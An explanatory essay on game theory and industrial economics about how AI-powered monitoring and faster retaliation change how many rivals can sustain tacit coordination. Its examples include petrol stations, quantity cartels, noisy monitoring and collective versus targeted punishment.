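# How AI monitoring changes the number of actors that can sustain tacit coordination

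## What is tacit coordination, and why should the number of actors matter?

Tacit coordination is restraint that rivals maintain without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it stops holding back. Economists have studied it mainly in pricing, where they call it tacit collusion. Most of them think it works only among a few actors, partly because cheating is harder to spot in a larger group. Cheap, fast monitoring by AI weakens that reason, but it is unclear by how much. If three rivals could hold back together before, could six do so now, or thirty? The answer matters for ordinary markets and for the companies that build the most capable AI models, each of which might delay a release or keep a costly safety commitment if it could see the others doing the same.

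Suppose three petrol stations share a crossroads, where each owner can see the other two price signs, and all three charge ten cents a litre more than they would if they competed hard. An owner who cuts the price by a cent will gain customers for about an hour, until the other two change their signs. All three will then sell about as much petrol as before, at a lower price. Each owner can foresee this, so nobody cuts. If thirty stations are spread across a city instead, no owner can see more than a few signs. One station could charge slightly less for weeks, drawing a few customers from each of the others, and most of the owners who lost customers would attribute the loss to the weather or roadworks. An owner who did notice would have to either let it pass or start a price war with twenty-nine stations, most of which had not cut their prices.

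In 1933, the economist Edward Chamberlin explained how two sellers could arrive at the monopoly price while remaining entirely independent. In a passage that Davies and Olczak (2008) quote in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, he reasoned that a seller with a single rival would see how badly its own price cut hurt that rival, would not expect the rival to put up with the loss, and so would not cut. This is tacit coordination, and it differs from a cartel, whose members talk and make promises. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, use the economists' term "tacit collusion" but note that "tacit coordination" might suit lawyers better, since the firms need not communicate at all.

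A shared price isn't always a sign of restraint. When crude oil becomes more expensive, all thirty owners may raise their prices in the same week, each for their own reasons. The two cases differ in what an owner would do if they knew the others would never respond to a price cut. In the crude oil case, the owner would leave the price alone because it already suits the station, whereas an owner at the crossroads would cut it immediately.

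The idea also applies to states, which are in a similar position to the station owners. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) starts from the fact that no central authority holds states to their promises, yet their dealings include arms control and tariff truces as well as arms races and trade wars.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose the three stations sell identical petrol, drivers always go to the cheapest, and the stations together make €300 of profit a day when they all charge the high price. The table shows one owner's profit for a single day.

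| This owner's choice | The other two keep the high price | The other two cut to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the high price | €100 | €0 |
| Cut the price | almost €300 | €0 |

Cutting the price is never worse for an owner than holding it, and it is much better if the others hold. Owners who met only once would all cut and earn nothing. But these owners meet every day, so they are in a repeated game, a model in which the same actors face the same choice again and again and can respond to what others did before. This lets them punish a deviation, which is a break from the shared restraint for private gain. The simplest way to do so is a trigger strategy, in which each owner keeps the high price as long as everyone else has kept it, and cuts to cost permanently once anyone deviates.

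The threat works only if the owners care enough about later profits. Economists express this with the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an actor gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ at 0.9, €100 tomorrow is worth €90 today, and €100 the day after is worth €81. An owner who keeps to the high price therefore expects 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, a total of €1,000. An owner who deviates gets almost €300 once and then nothing, so both owners do better by keeping to the high price.

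Ivaldi and colleagues explain that retaliation has to meet two conditions. It must cost the deviator more than the deviation gained, and the others must find it in their own interest to carry it out. Cutting prices to cost meets the second condition here, because once the rest have cut, no single owner gains by keeping the high price. Such a model shows which prices the owners could sustain, but there may be several, so it does not predict that they will arrive at the high one.

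### Why larger groups find it harder

If the same €300 is spread over thirty stations, each earns €10 a day from restraint. That stream is worth €100 at the same discount factor, while a deviator can still take almost €300, so restraint fails even though every owner can see every price. The basic reason more firms make coordination harder, according to Ivaldi and colleagues, is that a firm with a smaller share has more to gain from capturing everyone else's customers and less to lose when the arrangement collapses. In their version of the model, the lowest workable discount factor rises from 1/2 with two firms to 2/3 with three. The effect is weaker in markets where competition still leaves firms some profit, because that profit also shrinks as the group grows, which can make restraint more attractive by comparison.

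The shrinking share alone, however, is a weak reason to think that thirty petrol stations couldn't coordinate. A daily δ of 0.9 implies an unrealistically impatient owner. An owner who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a daily δ of about 0.9997, which makes even €10 a day worth more than €30,000 today. Thirty stations would not be too many if the others could be relied on to retaliate the morning after a price cut, but they may not find out about it for months.

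In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, George Stigler (1964) made the difficulty of policing rivals central to the study of oligopolies (markets with few sellers). He assumed that rivals would like to share a monopoly's profits and argued that this difficulty stops them. A secret price cut is profitable as long as it stays secret, and rivals must usually infer it from customers switching sellers, which can also happen for other reasons.

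Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, illustrate the argument with dice. Sixty buyers each roll a die every week to choose among six sellers. A seller expects ten sales, but chance alone leaves it below ten in about half of all weeks, and below eight in about half of those. After a bad week it cannot tell whether a rival has cheated. Starting a price war over bad luck would be expensive, so it waits for more data, and a cheat profits in the meantime. More sellers make these swings larger relative to each seller's average sales. With sixty buyers, the typical weekly swing (one standard deviation) is about 18 per cent of average sales for three sellers, 29 per cent for six and 70 per cent for thirty, at which point a seller can learn almost nothing from a single week's sales.

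Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before any rival had grounds for suspicion. He supposed that a seller becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many customers and one rival gains unusually many of them. With ten equal sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer returns to the same seller, the cheat can take business from each rival worth 5.4 per cent of the cheat's normal sales, or about 50 per cent across all nine. The amount per rival hardly changes with the number of sellers, so the total rises from 12 per cent with three sellers to more than 100 per cent with twenty, when his figures are added up in the same way. Part of that rise, however, comes from each seller having fewer customers to judge by.

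A firm can know that somebody cheated without knowing who. With three stations, an owner who has not cut prices and sees that one rival has not either knows that the third took the customers. With thirty, the lost customers scatter among many stations, which makes the cheater harder to identify. Attribution, the ability to name the deviator, determines what kind of retaliation is possible. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one chosen company's vessels. Such retaliation falls on the deviator alone. Rivals who cannot name the deviator can only punish collectively, for example through a general price war, which also hurts the firms that did not cheat.

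Larger groups also have more trouble settling on what counts as restraint. If they can't talk, they need a focal point, a standard obvious enough that each member expects the others to adopt it. A round-number price may serve as one. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, it is less clear whether a Christmas promotion or a quality improvement breaks the spirit of the arrangement. They call the link between group size and this difficulty intuitive but admit that little research supports it. Stigler thought the subject of the coordination mattered too, because rivals can easily see what they jointly want from favourable legislation but have no such clear common policy on directions of research.

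Finally, the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one will differ from the rest. A station with much cheaper supplies would prefer a lower common price. It also has less to fear from a price war, since it can still profit at a price that ruins the others. Antitrust authorities call such a firm a maverick, and one can be enough to end a whole group's restraint on price cutting.

These arguments all reach the same conclusion, but the evidence on numbers is less clear. Stigler found that newspaper advertising rates in 1939 were about 5 per cent above average in cities with one evening paper and about 5 per cent below in cities with two. Among local radio stations in four American states, where counties had between one and thirteen stations, rates were only about 5 per cent lower in counties with twice as many stations. He took this weak relationship as consistent with his theory,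 in which the number of buyers, their turnover and the relative sizes of the sellers matter as much as the number of sellers. That is fair, but such figures cannot show whether lower rates come from the collapse of tacit coordination or from ordinary competition, and Stigler did not regard his evidence as strong support for his theory.

Davies and Olczak examined more than 2,400 European Commission merger reports from 1990 to 2004 and found 62 that seriously discussed whether the merger would lead to tacit collusion. In the 25 cases where the Commission intervened, it cited tacit collusion as the reason in 29 of 222 markets, and two firms of similar size would have dominated nearly all of those 29. These decisions reflect what officials believed, so they are weak evidence of where tacit collusion really happens. Prosecuted cartels, by contrast, had six members on average, often of very unequal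 size. Perhaps talking lets a larger group agree on a standard and settle disputes over who cheated, or perhaps pairs of firms seldom need a cartel because they can collude tacitly. In *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, a survey of the field, Asker and Nocke (2021) say that economists still do not understand well why cartel members talk so much, and that theory remains poor at predicting which industries collude.

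### What AI monitoring can change

AI monitoring here covers software that tracks rivals' prices, models that search public and private records for signs of a deviation, and automated auditors that examine an organisation's data and systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes several such tools in use or under development. Regulators of electricity markets screen bids for prices that bunch together and for power plants that hold back capacity at the same time. Researchers have trained models on past cartel cases to identify rigged tenders, and have proposed software that searches firms' public statements for signals to competitors. Most of these tools serve authorities looking for collusion. A rival looking for deviation wants much the same information, but its monitoring has the opposite effect on collusion, which Idowu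 and colleagues note needs strong monitoring within the group and thrives when monitoring from outside is weak.

Among rivals, AI monitoring most directly affects the detection of cheating. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of learning of each secret discount, a seller who gives it to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of discovery. At 5 per cent, discovery is almost certain. He also calculated that in a market of ten sellers, the business a cheat can safely take falls from about 50 per cent of its normal sales to under 29 per cent when the nine honest sellers pool their information. In 1964 pooling required firms to share records, and one of those firms might itself be the cheat. Software that reads everyone's prices could give each seller a comparable view without any exchange between them. Carlton and Peltzman conclude more generally that collusion becomes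 more stable the faster sellers learn one another's prices, so buyers may benefit from keeping their discounts secret.

Attribution improves as well, provided the software observes each actor separately. An industry total that arrives every hour still names nobody.

Monitoring can make up for an actor's small share of the gains, though it doesn't increase that share. If the others detect a deviation and respond within an hour, the deviator earns only an hour's extra profit before losing the benefits of their restraint. Detecting a deviation immediately helps very little if the group then takes three months to decide what to do.

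Monitoring helps much less with the remaining two difficulties. Better data on prices and sales may help firms work out which common price would be most profitable, which Ivaldi and colleagues think plausible, but firms cannot use data to settle whether the Christmas promotion was a breach. The station with cheap supplies can afford a price war no matter how quickly the others start one.

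## How much does a faster response raise the number?

With a daily δ of 0.9, up to ten petrol stations could hold a high price. With ten, each owner would earn €30 a day by keeping the price high. That stream is worth €300 after discounting, the same amount one owner could take in a single day by undercutting the other nine.

### The benchmark

The same comparison works for any number of sellers. Suppose n identical sellers together make a profit of π in every period in which they all keep the high price. Each gets π/n now, the equivalent of δπ/n from the next period, δ²π/n from the one after, and so on for ever. Because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), restraint is worth

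π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller who undercuts the rest very slightly takes the whole of π once. The others then cut to cost, and nobody earns anything again. Restraint is therefore in each seller's interest if π/(n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive this condition and point out that market size does not affect it, because a larger π raises the rewards of cheating and of restraint in the same proportion. Solving for n gives the critical number, the largest number of actors for which restraint remains in each one's interest. This number equals 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5, 10 when δ is 0.9 and 100 when δ is 0.99.

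In this calculation, a period is the response lag, which is the time from a deviation to the others' retaliation. It includes the time needed to detect the deviation, decide on a response and carry it out. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two sellers who can change their prices only every T periods, and two who compete only every T periods. In both cases the required δ rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T), so the source of the delay makes no difference. If r is the yearly discount rate and L is the response lag in years, then δ = e^(−rL) and the critical number is 1/(1 − e^(−rL)).

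| Response lag | δ at r = 10% | Critical number at r = 10% | Critical number at r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.905 | 10 | 2 |
| One month | 0.992 | 120 | 24 |
| One week | 0.998 | 520 | 104 |
| One day | 0.9997 | 3,650 | 730 |

For short lags, the critical number is close to 1/(rL), so halving the lag roughly doubles it. As the lag approaches zero, the number grows without limit. The OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) likewise concludes from a similar model that any number of firms can sustain collusion if prices are fully transparent and firms can retaliate at once. It adds that real markets may seldom meet either condition.

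### Patience is rarely what limits the group

These numbers are far larger than the sizes of groups that seem to coordinate in practice, such as the pairs of firms in the European Commission's merger cases or the typical cartel, which has six members. The limit in laboratory markets is also usually below ten.

The formula also gives the slowest retaliation that would still sustain restraint. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, three sellers could hold a price if they expected retaliation within about four years, six if they expected it within 22 months, and thirty within four months. If six sellers who could retaliate within a month still failed to hold a price, impatience would explain the failure only if they discounted the future at more than 219 per cent a year, so something else must usually be stopping them.

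AI monitoring adds little when a group is far below the critical number. Suppose thirty station owners already learn of every price cut within a week. Software that tells them within an hour raises the critical number from 520 to 87,600, which makes no difference to a group of thirty. AI monitoring helps where deviations used to stay hidden for many months, or where nobody could be sure they had happened.

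Impatience can still matter if one member is much more impatient than the rest. In the price game, a seller with discount factor δ will refrain from undercutting only if its share of the joint profit is at least 1 − δ, so a group can sustain restraint only if these minimum shares add up to no more than 100 per cent. With a lag of one month, a seller that discounts at 10 per cent a year needs less than 1 per cent of the profit. One that is close to bankruptcy and discounts at 500 per cent needs 34 per cent. Ivaldi and colleagues show with three firms that the others can keep such a seller from undercutting by leaving it a larger share, until their own shares are so small that they would rather undercut too. The firms would probably struggle to settle on that share without talking.

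### When sellers choose quantities

A price cut captures the whole market only if buyers care only about price. In some industries, firms instead choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything produced. *OPEC as a cartel* (Heller, 2026) models oil exporters this way. Restraint then means producing less, and a country that pumps more oil also lowers the price of the oil it was already selling.

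Suppose that the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, and that after a deviation every seller returns to the one-shot equilibrium, the output it would choose if they met only once. Let each seller's profit under restraint equal 1. The most profitable deviation then earns (n + 1)²/4n for one period, and the one-shot equilibrium earns 4n/(n + 1)² in each period after that. With two sellers, a deviator gains 12.5 per cent once and then loses 11 per cent in every later period. With ten, it triples its profit once and then loses two-thirds. Restraint is in each seller's interest if

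δ ≥ (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

| Sellers | Required δ, price competition | Required δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Ivaldi and colleagues say that price and quantity competition are hard to compare in general, because choosing quantities weakens both the temptation to cheat and the punishment. In this linear case, the weaker temptation matters more when there are three or more sellers. At a δ of 0.9, the critical number is 33 in the quantity game and 10 in the price game. For short lags, it is roughly four times as large in the quantity game as in the price game.

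MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of lecture notes on implicit cartels, shows that the required δ still approaches 1 as the group grows, so quantity competition raises the limit without removing it. The chapter also examines a harsher "carrot and stick" punishment, in which all the firms flood the market at a loss for one period after a deviation and then return to restraint. A firm that refuses to take part triggers another round of punishment. If production costs are low but not zero, this threat can eliminate all of a deviator's later profit. At a δ of 0.9, however, it raises the critical number only from 33 to 37, because ordinary competition in a large group already destroys most of the profit.

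Exceeding the critical number also has a less abrupt effect here than in the price game, where one seller too many ends all restraint. The MIT chapter shows that sellers too impatient to keep output at the monopoly level can still hold it somewhat below the competitive level, so adding a member may weaken a group's restraint without ending it.

### What breaks the benchmark

Faster detection shortens only one part of the response lag. Suppose a group needs 30 days to notice a deviation and another 90 to retaliate. At a 10 per cent discount rate, its critical number is 30. If software cuts detection to an hour, the number rises to 41, and improving the software further can't raise it much.

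Some retaliation is slow because the firms are competing over capacity. A paper mill takes a long time to build and then runs for decades, so if one firm secretly expands, its rivals may find out too late to do anything but adapt. Ivaldi and colleagues report an analysis by the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn, prepared for a merger case involving the paper maker UPM-Kymmene, which found no scope for collusion over capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. If demand grows or plants do wear out, firms will keep building, and rivals can retaliate against a secret expansion by expanding first the next time, though only as fast as they can build.

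Buyers can also lengthen the lag. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which makes each contract more valuable and delays the next one. If a buyer places one order every two years, a supplier who undercuts its rivals is safe from retaliation for two years, even if they learn of its bid immediately. With that delay and a 10 per cent discount rate, the critical number is five. Simpson (1994), in *When Does New Entry Deter Collusion*, likewise lists the number of opportunities to observe and punish cheating as one factor in whether collusion can succeed.

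Limits on production capacity can work in the opposite direction, because a seller that cuts its price may be able to serve only part of the market. Suppose thirty equal sellers can together produce one and a half times what buyers want. A cheat can then increase its sales by only half, while the other twenty-nine can still supply the entire market and drive the price down to cost. Restraint therefore requires a δ of only 1/3, compared with 0.97 in the benchmark. For markets where the smaller firms cannot together meet all demand, Ivaldi and colleagues cite a result by Compte, Jenny and Rey in which the required δ equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, regardless of the number of sellers. One firm with half the capacity and twenty-nine firms sharing the rest would then need the same δ as two equal firms.

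The prospect of entry lowers the critical number, because competition from newcomers would reduce future profit whether or not anyone cheated. In a model from Ivaldi and colleagues, an entrant sometimes appears for one period and sells at cost. Extending their two-firm calculation to n firms gives a critical number of (1 − μδ)/(1 − δ), where μ is the chance of entry in each period. At a δ of 0.9, a 50% chance of entry reduces the number from ten to five. Vasconcelos, in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, finds that a potential entrant to a growing market may completely undermine the existing firms' collusion before it enters, even if all the firms could collude perfectly afterwards.

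The risk that a relationship will soon end has a similar effect. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) gives the market in the price game a probability α of closing after each period, so sellers weight the next period's profit by δ(1 − α) instead of δ. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same result when an outside innovator may wipe out the existing firms. If either event has a 50 per cent chance of happening each year, the critical number for a group that takes a month to respond falls from 120 to 15. For a group that takes a day to respond, the number is still about 460, so a fast response can offset a good deal of uncertainty about the future.

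A faster response cannot offset a known end date. If the sellers all know which day will be their last in the market, nobody can punish a price cut made that day, so they will all cut. The threat of retaliation on the last day therefore cannot deter a cut the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

The critical number falls when buyers learn about price cuts faster. The benchmark assumes that all buyers switch to the cheapest seller at once, but most drivers do not check thirty prices before filling up. If only a fraction g of the rivals' customers move to the price-cutter before the others retaliate, the critical number becomes 1 + δ/(g(1 − δ)). With a δ of 0.9, it is 91 if one customer in ten switches and ten if all of them do. An app that shows every price to drivers and owners alike therefore shortens the owners' response time but also makes the first hour of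 a price cut more profitable.

The OECD describes "digital butlers", programs that compare offers and buy for a consumer. They could also pool many consumers' orders, which would recreate the large, infrequent contracts of the vaccine example, or direct some purchases to new entrants when prices look coordinated. Whether faster information helps sellers avoid undercutting each other therefore depends partly on whether sellers or buyers can act on it first.

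### Why possible restraint may never start

All these formulas show when restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing its behaviour alone, but not whether actors will reach it. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that competing in every period as if it were the last is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game, however patient the firms are. This remains true when the critical number rises, because if twenty-nine station owners price at cost and will go on doing so, the thirtieth gains nothing by charging more.

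Evidence from real markets gives little reason to assume that tacit coordination is likely wherever it is possible. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) conclude that the conditions that should make collusion easier do not reliably indicate where cartels occur, though cartels are only partial evidence about tacit coordination.

One line of theory suggests that fast responses can rule out the competitive outcome. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers who each choose an algorithm, a rule that sets a seller's price in response to the other's price. The algorithms react almost instantly, but the sellers can replace them only occasionally. In the simplest version, there are two possible prices, low and high. Suppose seller A's algorithm always charges the low price. Seller B does better with an algorithm that matches A's price than with one that always charges the low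 price too. Matching loses B nothing at first, because both sellers still charge the low price. When A can next revise its algorithm, A sees that B will match any price, so A also switches to matching and starts at the high price. With standard forms of demand, the high price is the only equilibrium outcome. With more than two prices, both sellers still earn more than under competition in every equilibrium.

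The result depends on restricting strategies to those that respond to the current situation and ignore how the sellers got there, as Lamba and Zhuk mainly do. When they allow strategies that depend on the full history, equilibria with conflict reappear alongside the collusive ones. The argument also covers only two sellers. B's matching rule makes a high price worthwhile for A because B is A's only rival. With thirty sellers, A would gain nothing from B's rule unless the other twenty-eight had adopted similar ones.

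However quickly firms can respond, it is harder to get a high price started in a larger group. If an owner thinks each rival has an independent 95 per cent chance of charging the high price, the chance that all of them will is 90 per cent with two rivals and 23 per cent with twenty-nine. A single rival charging a low price is enough to take the owner's customers. The OECD also cites a problem that Reinhard Selten identified in 1973. When there are many firms, each would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' high prices, so they may all wait for someone else to begin.

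With fast monitoring, an owner who raises the price can see within an hour whether the others have followed. If nobody has, the owner can lower it again after losing an hour's sales, whereas the attempt might once have cost a week's. Owners can therefore afford to try more often, but each attempt still succeeds only if the others recognise it as an invitation and settle on the same price.

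## What if the monitoring is noisy or cannot say who deviated?

In the benchmark, owners learn of every price cut and never suspect one that did not happen. Sellers who have only the indirect evidence that Stigler described must retaliate on suspicion to deter rivals from cutting prices, and they lose more profit by doing so as the group grows.

### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand.

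The firms in this model use a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted total. Once the price falls below it, they all switch to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that exceeds its share earns more immediately but makes such a price war more likely. Restraint holds if this added risk exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more.

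No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so when the price drops, every firm knows that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they let the drop pass, overproducing would carry no risk and restraint would no longer be in any firm's interest. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by restricting its output alone.

Price wars are therefore part of how firms sustain collusion, and seeing one does not show that collusion has failed. Green and Porter describe an industry whose trade association circulates prices every week. If the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks, the industry will have about one war a year and spend a fifth of its time fighting. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. However, the railways had an explicit cartel, and Green and Porter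 think firms would probably need an agreement to settle on such a complicated rule.

Software that separates weak demand from overproduction would make false alarms rarer but would not eliminate them because, as Green and Porter note, a price corrected for predictable changes in demand still contains errors. The firms in their model also cannot single out a suspected firm for punishment.

### How accidents add up

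Suppose a monitoring system can show only that someone in the group deviated, and each actor has a 1 per cent chance each month of appearing to deviate when it has not. Even if nobody deviates, a group of five will have a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months, a group of 50 in 39 per cent, and a group of 500 in more than 99 per cent. If every alarm starts a price war, the group of five will start one by mistake about once every 20 months, and the group of 500 almost every month.

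In a large group, the alarm also does little to deter cheating. In a group of five, a deviator who is certain to set it off raises the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. In a group of 500, the chance is above 99 per cent even when nobody cheats, so a deviator adds less than one percentage point.

A group that can count suspicious cases might tolerate a few and retaliate only when there are unusually many. But with 500 actors, about five look guilty in a typical month, and the number often varies by two in either direction, so one real deviator would hardly stand out.

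The problem largely disappears if the system reports on each actor by name and the others can retaliate against that actor alone. Deviating then raises an actor's chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 500, about five innocent actors would still be punished each month, but the rest could carry on as before.

### How much information a larger group needs

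In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) calculate how the amount of information a group needs grows with its size. They begin with a case where size makes no difference. Each period, every member decides whether to contribute to a common project. Everyone receives a benefit equal to the fraction of members who contributed, and each contributor pays a fixed cost, say one half. The members then observe a one-bit signal of whether anyone failed to contribute, and if anyone did, they all stop contributing for good. A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain contributions in a group of any size, because one member's failure to contribute always changes the signal.

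This no longer works if members sometimes fail to contribute by mistake. In a large group, someone nearly always makes a mistake, so any one member's choice barely changes the signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, for a given discount factor, the number of bits the group needs each period grows in proportion to its membership.

In the general model, each actor's outcome depends on its chosen action and on chance, which affects each actor independently. The group observes a signal that depends only on these outcomes. For example, a farmer who intends to stay within a quota may exceed it after an unusually good harvest. Every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, whatever the actor chooses.

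Sugaya and Wolitzky measure monitoring by its channel capacity, C, which is the most that one period's signal could reduce an observer's uncertainty about all the actors' outcomes, on average. A signal with two possible values has a capacity of at most one bit, and a signal with eight values at most three. If N is the number of actors, restraint is impossible when

(1 − δ)N / C

is large, or in other words when the information per actor, C/N, is small compared with the actors' impatience, 1 − δ.

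An actor holds back only if deviating would change what the others observe. The more the signal reveals about that actor's outcome, the larger this change can be. Because accidents happen independently, the information about all the actors cannot add up to more than C, which leaves at most C/N for the average actor. If that share is tiny, the others will see much the same signal whether or not a typical actor deviates, and only a very patient actor would hold back because of the slight effect on the future.

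The theorem puts a limit on how much profit the actors can be giving up by holding back. The average gain that an actor could make by deviating for one period is at most

κū √(δC / ((1 − δ)N)).

Here ū is the largest possible difference between an actor's payoffs in one period, and κ equals √2(1 − 2π)/π, where π is the minimum probability of an accident. (C is in natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69.) Because the limit grows with the square root of patience, making the actors about a hundred times more patient raises it only tenfold. Patient actors can judge one another over longer stretches, but a single deviation is harder to pick out from a long record.

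This formula is more useful for seeing how the requirement grows than for calculating a critical number. With a one-bit signal, a δ of 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance of an accident, the limit falls to a tenth of ū only when the group has about 5,000 members, and the formula rules out nothing for a group of thirty.

Two of the assumptions also affect how widely the result applies. If accidents are not independent, as when one storm disrupts everyone's deliveries, the limit need not tighten as the group grows. The limit also concerns the average actor, so a large group can sustain coordination with little information if few of its members are tempted to deviate. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, one seller might cut quality and many buyers have no reason to cheat, so monitoring the seller is enough, however many buyers there are.

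Sharing the same information more efficiently does not help. The limit would be the same if only a trusted intermediary saw the signal and privately advised each actor what to do. To help, an AI system in that role would have to collect more information about the actors, and the kind of information matters a great deal.

If the group watches one aggregate, such as a market price or the total catch from a shared fishery, C has a ceiling that does not rise with N. The required patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), then grows at least in proportion to the size of the group. Measuring the aggregate more precisely helps only a little. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, halving their size adds at most one bit for the whole group. Even a perfect count of how many of 500 actors deviated contains less than nine bits, whereas 500 separate yes-or-no reports can contain 500 bits.

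When each actor is reported on separately, C grows with N. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the ratings on eBay and Airbnb, where each new seller or host adds a new stream of information. C also grows with N when software reads every firm's prices, and it would if there were an auditor inside each AI company. A model that forecasts demand explains more of the movement in a single market price, but it doesn't make C grow with N.

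The group also does not have to watch everyone all the time. Suppose each actor faces the same independent chance of an audit in each period, and everyone sees the result. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the actors can then sustain almost any outcome that leaves all of them clearly better off than the one-shot equilibrium, if (1 − δ)N log N / C is small enough. This condition differs from the earlier one only by the factor log N, so only a narrow range of cases lies between those where restraint is possible and those where it is not.

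If the audits cover a fixed share of the actors, the required patience grows only with log N. Going from 30 actors to 3,000 raises log N from 3.4 to 8.0, so 1/(1 − δ) would have to a little more than double. If the group can run only ten audits per period whatever its size, 1/(1 − δ) would have to rise by a factor of more than 200.

The proof divides time into long blocks. During each block, every actor builds up a score from its own audits, and that score determines how well the others treat it in the next block. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over a long block, but occasionally an actor's score reaches its limit by chance, and the prospect of a better or worse score no longer motivates that actor. Everyone's behaviour then has to change until the block ends. A larger group is more likely to contain such an actor, so it needs somewhat longer blocks and more patience, which is where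 the log N comes from.

The benchmark's critical number still applies to the petrol stations, however good the audits are, because the theorem assumes that the gain from one deviation stays bounded as the group grows. If the market expands with the number of stations, the gain from undercutting all of them grows too. If the market stays the same size, each station's share still shrinks as stations are added.

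### Punishing the deviator or punishing everyone

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers organises more than 7,000 producers, who account for over 90 per cent of Canada's maple syrup, and monitors each member's sales. A producer who breaks the rules may face a search of the sugar shack, the impounding of syrup, fines, legal action and eventually the loss of the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky use the federation to illustrate how large groups seem to cooperate by watching individuals closely and punishing only those who break the rules. Producers do not appear to follow the rules for fear of starting a price war among all 7,000.

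The federation is a government-approved cartel, so it is not an example of tacit coordination. Rivals without an agreement could not search one another's premises, and in many markets the only punishment they have is collective. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that relying on collective punishment limits large groups far more than a lack of information does. They show that if the actors' future payoffs all move together, or if the actors form two camps and one camp's gain is the other's loss, then 1/(1 − δ) must grow roughly exponentially with N.

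Suppose the group counts how many members showed restraint and punishes everyone if the number falls below a threshold. A threshold close to the expected number causes frequent accidental punishment, which destroys the value of restraint. A much lower threshold makes accidental punishment rare, but it also makes it very unlikely that one deviator will push the count below the threshold. The punishment must then be enormous to deter anyone, and because it consists of lost future profit, it can be that large only if the actors care about the very distant future.

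Sugaya and Wolitzky explain the result with a simplified version in which the count follows a normal distribution. The table applies this version to actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of behaving badly by accident and who could gain half of ū by deviating. The last column converts the required patience into a response lag, using a discount rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Actors | Required 1/(1 − δ) | Longest workable response lag |
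|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 22 months |
| 500 | 960 | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 15 minutes |

With these figures, collective punishment remains possible for thirty actors, or even a few hundred. The exponential growth becomes dominant somewhere between 500 and 1,000 actors. More frequent accidents (up to one in two) or a stronger temptation would lower that threshold. The figures are only necessary conditions, so a group that meets them may still fail.

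Better identification of deviators does not relax this limit. If the only possible response is a price war, the group decides only whether to start one, and for that decision knowing who deviated is no more useful than an accurate count of how many did. AI monitoring that improves attribution therefore raises the number of actors that can sustain coordination in this model only if they can also target their retaliation. Neighbouring petrol stations might do so by cutting prices only near the deviator. Firms that all sell at a single market price cannot target a price cut in this way.

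Monitoring might also help by distinguishing accidents from deliberate breaches, so that the group could forgive the accidents. The model rules this out by assuming that the group's signal depends on the actors' choices only through outcomes. An auditor who can read internal plans and messages may sometimes be able to tell an accident from a deliberate breach.

### When faster observation hurts

The table also assumes that a reading after 15 minutes is as accurate as one after four days. This is reasonable for a posted price, which an owner can read exactly at any moment, but not for evidence that accumulates gradually.

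Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish between partners discounting the future less, being able to change their actions more often, and receiving accumulated information sooner. These changes have different effects when monitoring is noisy. They have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, which is why the benchmark could treat every kind of delay as a single response lag.

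Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), find conditions under which very fast responses eliminate collusion. In their model, two firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. They learn about each other only from a price that depends on their total output and fluctuates continuously, without sudden jumps. As the time between output adjustments shrinks towards zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn without colluding.

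Suppose the firms switch from monthly to daily decisions. The gain from cheating for one period falls by a factor of about 30, which helps them, but a daily average price is about five and a half times as noisy as a monthly one. The firms can still choose a trigger that deters cheating, but the number of false alarms per decision falls only roughly in proportion to the square root of the period's length. With 30 times as many decisions, they have roughly five times as many false alarms each month. As the periods get even shorter, price wars eventually wipe out everything the firms gain from restraint.

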